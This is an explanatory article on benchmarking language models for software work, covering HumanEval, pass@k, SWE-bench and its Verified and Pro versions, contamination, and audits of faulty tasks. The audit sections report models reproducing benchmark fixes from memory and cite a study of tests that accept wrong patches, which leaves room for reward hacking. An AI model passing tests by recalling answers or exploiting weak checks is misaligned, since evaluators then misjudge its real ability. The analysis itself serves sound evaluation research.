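# Evaluating language models on software engineering work beyond single coding tasks

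## What HumanEval and SWE-bench measure

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers and AI companies use to compare language models. Most published coding scores come from benchmarks that test one kind of work. In HumanEval (2021), the model writes a short function. In SWE-bench (2023), it fixes a reported problem in real software. Software engineers do both, but they also restructure old code, write documentation and tests, answer colleagues' questions about how a program works, and research which library or database to use. A score for fixing reported problems does not measure how well a model would do these other tasks. Still, many parts of later evaluations come from HumanEval and SWE-bench, so it helps to know how the two work.

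### HumanEval: a short function and its tests

Researchers at OpenAI built HumanEval to test Codex, an early model they had trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote all 164 problems by hand because the training data covered a large part of GitHub, including solutions to many existing programming exercises (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

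Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function, which contains its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the body. Automated unit tests then call the finished function with particular inputs and compare each result with the right answer. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

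One HumanEval problem requires adding the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. Codex solved this problem in 17% of its attempts. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a problem that only required adding one to every number in a list, and in 0.5% at one that required undoing a simple cipher that rotates each group of three letters by one place.

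The benchmark runs the model's code even though it has a reference solution (a known good answer, usually written by a human). Many earlier evaluations compared the model's text with the reference, but programmers can write the same function in many ways, and a wrong program can look very similar to a right one. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. On the problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect Codex answers overlapped heavily.

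### Deriving pass@k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the share of tasks it solves depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.

The obvious way to estimate it is to generate *k* answers and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number *n* of answers and count the correct ones, *c*. Then they calculate how often a random handful of *k* answers out of the *n* would include at least one correct answer. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible handfuls, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A handful with no correct answer must come entirely from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those. Hence

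$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark score is the average of this number over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 succeed. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, which is just the success rate. For *k* = 5 there are 252 possible handfuls, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. (If there are fewer than *k* failures in total, every handful contains a success and the result is 1.)

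Chen and colleagues warn that computing pass@5 directly from the success rate of 0.3, as 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, gives a biased estimate. The formula above is right on average because, if the model's true success rate is *p*, any *k* of its attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and averaging over sets of *k* attempts does not change that. The shortcut instead raises an uncertain estimate of the failure rate to the power *k*. For *k* above 1 that curve bends upwards, so overestimating the failure rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, and the resulting pass@k is too low on average.

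The meaning of a score depends heavily on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Even the cipher problem, with a 0.5% success rate per attempt, has about a 39% chance of being solved at least once in a hundred attempts. But someone has to pick the working answer out of the hundred, and a programmer using a model for autocompletion has no ready-made tests for doing so. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 100 answers from Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions. Choosing with the tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%. For someone who needs every attempt to work, the relevant number is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

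### SWE-bench: a real codebase and a reported problem

HumanEval problems are self-contained, and most can be solved in a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from work that human developers had already done on GitHub, so that the model must first work out how a large program is organized. A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their full history. Users file issues, which are bug reports or feature requests, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

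The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Each one runs as follows:

1. The evaluator restores the repository to its state before the human fix. On average this snapshot has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, leaving out tests.
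2. The model receives the snapshot and the text of the issue, typically around 195 words.
3. The model produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.
4. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. If these now pass, the issue counts as fixed.
5. The evaluator also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix (a median of 51 per task). These must keep passing, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.

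A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks resolved, called the resolve rate. The model has no access to these tests, so they are called hidden tests. The human developer's change serves as the reference solution, but the model's patch need not resemble it. The reference solutions are small compared with the codebase, averaging 33 lines across 1.7 files.

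One of the tasks, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from source code. A user reported that a Sphinx extension did not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The issue pointed to the suspect code and included an example that reproduced the fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained on thousands of other GitHub fixes, and made it easier by supplying the full text of the files that needed editing. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. SWE-Llama's patch failed a hidden test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected output. The patch might well have satisfied the person who filed the issue, but not users who kept the setting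 off.

### Agents and harnesses

In the original 2023 experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. That figure is now out of date, and it depended on the test setup as well as the model. Claude 2 could not open files or run anything. A keyword search chose files that resembled the issue text, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, it still missed every file edited in the human fix in almost half the tasks. Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the tasks even when given the right files, so the search explained only some of the failures.

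Most evaluations since then have used agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). It can search the code, reproduce the bug, try a change, run the project's existing tests and try again. The software that supplies the tools and runs the model in a loop is called the harness, or scaffold.

A new harness can change a score as much as a new model can. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with one called CodeR. A leaderboard that mixes harnesses therefore ranks combinations of model and harness. The SWE-bench site lists many kinds of system together, but it also keeps a separate "Bash Only" table for comparing the models themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench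 Verified* page gives results from the group's own harness on 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI upgraded that harness significantly in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade are not cleanly comparable.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench took its issue texts and tests from projects whose developers didn't write them for a benchmark, and some tasks were close to impossible. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three found a serious fault, such as an issue text too vague to act on or tests that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI concedes was probably overzealous. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

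A typical task that passed the review for SWE-bench Verified involves a function in sympy, a mathematics library, that crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The issue shows the crash, and the hidden test checks that the same input now gives the right result. GPT-4o's best score on Verified was 33.2%, about double its 16% on the full SWE-bench. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

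Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short. The reviewers judged that an experienced developer could do 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) reports that 161 need only one or two lines changed. The benchmark it introduces, from Scale AI, leaves out such small edits. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files, and its tasks come from 41 repositories in several programming languages. It also specifies tasks more fully, giving the agent a list of requirements besides the problem statement and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call. People write the requirements with the hidden tests in view. A sound solution should therefore not fail merely because it uses a different function name.

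SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 private so it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from startups' private codebases, and Scale AI publishes only the results for these. The split is a defence against contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. For the same reason, all the open-source repositories in Pro have licences, such as the GPL, that make commercial reuse legally difficult.

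In the 2025 results, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. Familiarity with the public repositories could also produce a gap, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Scores in 2026

In June 2026 R&D World (2026) collected the following resolve rates from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents:

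| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | no score given | 58.6% |

That comparison does not include HumanEval. SWE-bench Verified is close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ by half a percentage point, which is two or three tasks out of 500. OpenAI had already stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests, which it describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*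 that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

Both companies have released newer models since the June table, most recently those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models still fall short of full marks on new, harder tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write new change requests for real projects and kept the 100 on which current models did worst. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with the resolve rates above. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

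### What these designs have in common

A HumanEval problem and a Pro task differ greatly in size, but the measurement is much the same. This is also true of MBPP, another well-known set of short Python problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP a month after HumanEval, and Deng and colleagues count roughly 1,000 problems in it.

In each benchmark, every task is to write or change code so that it behaves as described. SWE-bench Pro has the widest range of tasks, covering bug fixes, new features, security, performance, and a few cases of refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. But refactoring is graded the same way as a bug fix, by running tests, so a change that passes them would get full marks even if it left the structure as muddled as before.

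The grader also checks only the final code. An agent gets the same score whether it reached that code by careful diagnosis or by trial and error, and whether it explained the change well, badly or not at all. No one has to build the next feature on top of the code.

Grading relies only on tests. Jimenez and colleagues themselves cautioned that this was not enough, because model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a human's. Claude 2's patches averaged about 20 lines, while the human fixes for the same tasks averaged 44, partly because the humans often improved the surrounding code. Tests don't measure most of these differences. They also can't grade a documentation page or a report, because there is no code to run. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes this limit for all grading by execution.

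For such outputs, evaluators commonly write a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. One criterion for a documentation page might be that it states what happens when a file is missing. A person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, then checks the answer against the list. Both methods lose some of the advantages of HumanEval and SWE-bench, because someone has to decide which criteria matter, and the person or LLM judge can misread an answer, which can't happen with a unit test.

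## Choosing which kinds of software work to test

Evaluators usually choose issue resolution, the kind of work in SWE-bench, because tests can grade it. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, accepts that a model with a high SWE-bench score may also be good at documentation and debugging, but says we can't assume it is. He contrasts the benchmark with a 2024 study in which 26 engineers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on real projects. Copilot saved them about a third of their time on the tasks they used it for, with the largest savings in documentation and the smallest in debugging and refactoring. Coding tools have changed a great deal since, so the figures are out of date, but a bug-fixing score alone would not have shown how much the savings varied between kinds of work.

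There is newer evidence for refactoring. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, ran GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 on RefactorBench, a set of refactoring tasks that each involve several files. The models succeeded on 62% and 51% of the tasks, but both failed every task of one type, Extract Class, in which the programmer splits an overgrown unit of code into two. GPT-5.2 also failed every task that required moving a class. (Frontier models now score above 96% on SWE-bench Verified, but those are newer models, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison.)

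Different kinds of software work draw on overlapping skills. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a 92-billion-parameter coding model extra training on 4,572 successful refactoring runs. Its RefactorBench score rose by 18 percentage points, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests issue resolution, rose by about 5. The model got better at building a repository from scratch when run with two harnesses, but worse with two others. An issue-resolution score is therefore some evidence of how well a model does other work, and that evidence is stronger the more closely scores on the two kinds of work correlate across models.

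### Five other kinds of work

A good **refactoring** leaves the program's behaviour unchanged and makes later changes easier. Behavioural tests would pass even if the agent did nothing, so an evaluator can also test the code's structure. For a renamed function, Ebrahimi and colleagues check that the new name is present and the old one is gone. This works when the task specifies the exact change. Renames made up 96.4% of the training tasks the researchers generated, and they did not try to judge whether a change improved the design. There are many good ways to make a module easier to extend, so an evaluator has no single structure to test for.

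In **test writing**, the agent produces tests that should pass on correct code and fail when the code is wrong in a way that matters. If an agent's test for a function that calculates shipping costs only checks that the function returns a number, it will pass on the correct function and on almost every broken version. The evaluator therefore has to run the agent's tests on faulty code too, such as a version of a program from before a known bug was fixed. Even then, the results don't show whether a test will break whenever someone reorganizes the code without changing what it does, or whether a developer who sees the test fail could tell what went wrong.

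**Documentation** should be accurate and contain what its readers need. An evaluator can run any code examples in it, but these might all work even if the page omits something important, such as a warning that the function deletes the original file.

**Codebase questions** are requests for an explanation, such as why a nightly job retries three times before giving up. A good answer is correct and points to the relevant code so the person asking can check it. The agent doesn't change any code, so hidden tests can't grade the answer. An evaluator could use only questions with short, exact answers, such as the name of a function, but that would exclude most questions about why the code is written the way it is or what a change would break.

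**Research synthesis** means finding sources on a technical question, such as which of two databases suits a product, and combining them into a cited report. The sources should support the report's claims and apply to the versions the team would use, and the recommendation should fit the team's constraints. Building and timing a prototype would check one claim in such a report. A new release of either database can change the right recommendation, whereas the right fix for a bug rarely changes this way.

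### How developers spend their time

Surveys of working developers give one estimate of how much each kind of work matters. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. These figures seem to be medians, so the 16 shares need not add up to 100%. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, which ran in mid-2024 during a company-wide push on security.

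Other surveys also found a low figure for coding. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, earlier collected 5,971 responses at Microsoft and concluded that developers spend little time on development. Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the same list of 15 activities to 192 engineers working from home. The average shares in the two surveys correlated at 0.84. Coding took 15% of the time in the Microsoft survey. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reports that coding took 18% and 20% in the two rounds of the pandemic survey, and documentation took 5% and 4%.

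Estimates of how much time developers spend coding depend more on how coding is defined than on which developers are studied. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys in which developers spend 11% to 16% of the week actively coding, and a study that counted debugging and refactoring as coding and found a figure above 60%.

AI tools are also changing the mix of work engineers do. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used such tools, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025, with 95 people answering both. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and the balance of their work shifted modestly towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, for directing an AI system and then evaluating and correcting its output. Their data are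 the engineers' own impressions, not recorded hours.

### What developers ask agents to do

Developers don't send a coding agent to their meetings, so their working week is only a rough guide to the tasks an agent will get. SWE-chat is a more direct source. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from 707 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs each session and links it to the code they went on to save. By September 2026 the data contained more than 229,000 user prompts from 589 users. A language model labelled each prompt with its main purpose:

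| Main purpose of the prompt | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Use git, the version-control system | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug | 12.1% |
| Refactor, write tests or connect systems (combined) | 13.5% |
| Other | 31.5% |

Understanding code is the most common specific purpose, ahead of both writing and debugging it. In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that ended up in the project. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, similarly reports that much of the work produced understanding before any code change, or led to no recorded code change. An evaluation that only grades patches would leave this work out.

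The exact shares are less reliable. The labelling model saw each prompt without the conversation around it, so a reply such as "yes, do that" would probably go under "other". It matched the agreed human label on 76 of 100 test prompts, and two human annotators working separately agreed with each other on 68 of 90. No label covered documentation or research, so their shares are unknown. The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% came from Entire.io's own repository.

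The table counts prompts, but the shares could also be measured by the agent's working time. That would give code writing a larger share, because agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes on prompts to create, refactor or connect code, compared with 3.5 minutes on prompts to understand or test it.

### Where existing benchmarks concentrate

The supply of benchmarks doesn't match this mix. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, reviewed 291 benchmarks released before June 2025:

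| Activity | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Coding assistance | 124 |
| Quality management | 111 |
| Requirements and design | 25 |
| Software testing | 25 |
| Maintenance | 13 |
| Running live systems (AIOps) | 6 |

Of the 124 benchmarks for coding assistance, 102 include code generation, 11 include summarizing code, and only 3 include reasoning about it. The counts add up to 304, apparently because 13 benchmarks that cover several tasks appear twice. Two of those 13, HumanEval and MBPP, are actually single-task benchmarks.

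Ease of grading probably explains much of the imbalance. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with US employment data and found that most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. The paper attributes this to convenience, since researchers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Within software engineering, the same preference would lead them to test code generation more than explanation.

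Some researchers combined several kinds of work early on. CodeXGLUE, a 2021 collection from Microsoft researchers, had ten tasks, including finding duplicated code, translating between programming languages and summarizing a function in words. It scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference text, a method that has the same drawback for summaries as for code. DevBench, from 2024, covered the design, setup, implementation and testing of small projects. More recent suites such as SWE Atlas test agents in larger, real repositories.

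### SELU: 17 tasks without code

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Non-Code Software Engineering Tasks* (Peña and Herbold, 2025) tests models on some of the work that accompanies programming. Its benchmark, SELU (Software Engineering Language Understanding), combines 17 tasks from existing public datasets. Fourteen are classification tasks, such as deciding whether an issue reports a bug, whether a message is rude, or whether a requirement is functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (how well it should do it). The other three are estimating the effort a planned piece of work will take, finding technical terms in a text, and filling in missing verbs in a specification.

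Each task has known answers, so a program can do the grading. For classification, SELU uses a measure called macro F1. For one class, such as functional requirements,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of items the model correctly put in the class, *FP* the number it wrongly put there, and *FN* the number it missed. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a model can't score well by always choosing the commonest one. The requirements dataset has 255 functional and 370 non-functional items. A model that called everything non-functional would be right 59% of the time. Its F1 would be 740/995, or 0.74, for the non-functional class and 0 for the functional one, giving a macro F1 of only 0.37.

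Peña and Herbold trained 22 open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions without any examples. They also trained two simple baselines, including one that combines word counts with decision trees. These are some of the average scores on the 15 tasks that every system could attempt:

| System | Average score |
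| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B (trained on the tasks) | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (trained on the tasks) | 0.747 |
| CodeLlama 7B (trained on the tasks) | 0.719 |
| Word counts and decision trees (trained on the tasks) | 0.622 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (instructions only) | 0.505 |
| GPT-4o (instructions only) | 0.489 |

The trained systems had seen at least 500 examples of how each dataset's creators applied their labels, so the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that it understands software work better. Even the word-count baseline beat both of the larger models. The standard for a good-quality question on a programming forum, for instance, is partly a convention that a model has to learn. Comparing the trained models with each other is fairer. In that comparison, extra pretraining on code brought only modest gains, and estimating effort remained among the hardest tasks. All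 of these models are now old. SELU also deliberately leaves out tasks that require writing, so it doesn't test documentation or research synthesis.

The average also gives every task equal weight. Three of the 15 tasks classify code comments, in Java, Python and Pharo, so one narrow activity makes up a fifth of the average.

### Frequency, cost of error and expected weakness

Sampling tasks by **frequency** produces a score that estimates how well a model will do on a typical request. A company can label a sample of its own agent sessions to find how common each kind of task is, which would suit it better than using the frequencies from SWE-chat. Two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, already use test tasks made from SWE-chat sessions. But people may stop asking for things that agents do badly, so tasks sampled from session logs can miss weaknesses. Common requests can also be too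 easy to separate good models. For example, Git operations make up an eighth of the prompts in SWE-chat, and many are probably routine.

Choosing work by the **harm from errors** favours tasks in which a mistake does serious damage or is hard to notice. A wrong answer about where a function is defined wastes a few minutes, while a refactoring that changes how a payment system rounds amounts could go unnoticed for months. Security is another example. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code from SWE-chat. It flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines when agents wrote virtually all the code, and 0.12 when humans wrote it. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators mostly have to guess how much harm an error would do. If they set the weight of each kind of work before seeing any results, they at least can't adjust the weights to favour a particular model.

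Choosing tasks where models are **expected to be weak** shows developers what to improve and delays saturation. For example, the RefactorBench results would justify including several Extract Class tasks. Pigott went further in ExpertCrowd-SWE by keeping the 100 tasks on which current models did worst. Scores on such a set understate everyday performance. They can also be unfair to the models used for the selection. Some of those models' failures were bad luck or peculiar to them, so a new model of equal ability would tend to score higher.

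It is usually better to include enough tasks of each kind to measure performance on that kind, then weight the results by importance. The number of tasks doesn't have to match the weights. If research synthesis makes up 5% of the work, a suite of 100 tasks sampled by frequency would have only five research tasks. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate, √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*), would be 22 percentage points with five tasks and 11 with twenty.

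### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The overall score is then the sum of each kind's score multiplied by its weight, with weights that add up to 1. Here are invented scores for two models, with one set of weights based on frequency and another on cost of error:

| Kind of work | Model A | Model B | Frequency weight | Cost weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue resolution | 90 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
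| Codebase questions | 80 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Refactoring | 50 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Research synthesis | 60 | 75 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Overall, by frequency** | **80** | **76** | | |
| **Overall, by cost** | **66** | **74** | | |

Model A wins by 4 points with the frequency weights and loses by 8 with the cost weights. A plain average is also a choice of weights, 0.25 for each kind of work, and it puts B ahead by 75 to 70. The ranking would hold under any weights only if one model did at least as well as the other on every kind of work. Publishing the four separate scores lets readers apply weights that suit their own work.

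The weights can also be misleading if some scores vary much more than others. Suppose a lenient documentation rubric gives every model between 88 and 90 points, while refactoring scores range from 40 to 80. Even with half the total weight, documentation could change the gap between two models' overall scores by at most one point, while refactoring could change it by up to four points with a weight of only 0.1.

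## Writing the tasks and checking that they are fair

Each task needs an instruction, a codebase and a grader that fit together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Nobody can check all possible solutions, so evaluators can't prove that a benchmark meets this standard, but they can find many of the tasks that don't. In 2026 OpenAI found large numbers of invalid tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and then in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement.

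### Mined tasks and authored tasks

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro mine their tasks from the history of GitHub projects. Mining takes little effort and works on a large scale. Every task is a change that a real project's maintainers wanted, and it already comes with a reference solution and a set of tests.

The main weakness of mined tasks is that they rely on the developers' own tests. A developer who fixes a bug writes a test to confirm that fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and has no reason to consider how someone with only the issue text might fix it. The fix is also public, so a model may have seen it in training. Automatic mining also leaves out some kinds of change. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that when a change adds a new function, the pipeline can fail to run the new tests on the old code, because they call the missing function and the program won't build. Existing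 pipelines discard such cases as errors, which excludes many feature requests.

The alternative is to have engineers write tasks for the benchmark, which takes far more expert time per task. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, each engineer chose a codebase they knew well, wrote a change request for a recent version of it, and solved the request themselves. They could not use any bug that someone had already fixed in public. Pigott reports that 39 engineers contributed and that the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them, so the benchmark partly reflects what a small group finds interesting or difficult. The surrounding code is also still public, so evaluators who want code that models can't have seen need private company codebases, as in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

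### Long and short instructions

One SWE-Bench Pro task asks for a change to Open Library, an online book catalogue, so that it can fetch missing book details from Google Books. The 6,008-character instruction names the files to change and the functions to create, and describes what each function should take and return. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* compares this instruction with a 639-character request that is written as a chat message and doesn't name any piece of code.

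With the long version, the hidden tests can safely call the new functions by name. But much of the design work is already done, and an agent may only have to fill in the parts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, found that the requirements often go well beyond what the tests need. Dan and colleagues give an example from Tutanota, an email service, in which the instruction specified which error-handling block to edit. Their repaired version specifies only how errors from the encryption library should reach the rest of the program.

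A short request is closer to what people type, and it tests whether the agent can work out the details. But a short request may have several reasonable readings when the grader accepts only one. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the agent could find the missing information in the repository. If every command in a program prints dates in the same format, the grader can fairly require that format from a new command even if the request doesn't mention it, but it can't fairly require a function name that appears nowhere. ExpertCrowd-SWE's instructions to authors let tasks rely on unwritten conventions that an agent could discover in the repository, but not on unstated facts that are missing from it. The resulting requests have a median length of 148 words, although the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

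### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious problems with the tests or the instruction in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a task that a good model keeps failing is more likely to be faulty. Still, 82 tasks are 16% of the 500, and three developers had already screened each one in 2024. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. An audit that starts from failures will also miss tasks with weak tests, because models pass those. Rajan (2026) looked for this fault directly in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*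 and found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 Verified tasks had tests that accepted a wrong patch.

The February audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it. An equally good programmer who had never seen the later version of Django would probably have failed the tests.

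OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and could change its approach after each reply. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 could have given answers away in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models remembered some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

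The same kind of probing found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### Four kinds of flaw in SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task inside its codebase and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each task, which identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks among them.

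The flaws fall into four types.

**Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions because of how they are implemented. In one example from the February audit, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show type information. The human developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the user's request. A solution that produces correct diagrams but names the function differently fails at the import, before any test runs.

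**Underspecified instructions** leave out behaviour that the tests check. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task is based on a change to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three separate issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue and failed on the other two.

**Misleading instructions** contradict the tests. One Pro task asks the agent to turn a book's table of contents into text. Its examples show one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the examples exactly will fail. Sometimes the tests are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, whose developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the original tests, so an agent has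 to reproduce the mistake to pass.

**Low-coverage tests** don't check enough of the requested change. The same audit found a task from the forum software NodeBB that asks for registration with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Dan and colleagues found another Flipt task whose tests cover only what happens when a new cache runs into errors, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

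The first three types make scores too low, and low coverage makes them too high. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, or to be the same size for every model.

### How models pass broken tasks

The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 587 − 531 = 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, the minimum is 105. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of the 531, about 109 of its passes were on the 200 broken tasks.

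Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. OpenAI's agent-assisted review put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in the low-coverage category. Even if the model passed all 30, at least 26 of the 56 passes were on tasks with other flaws, where correct solutions tend to fail. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), so at least 36 of the 105 passes were on tasks with other flaws.

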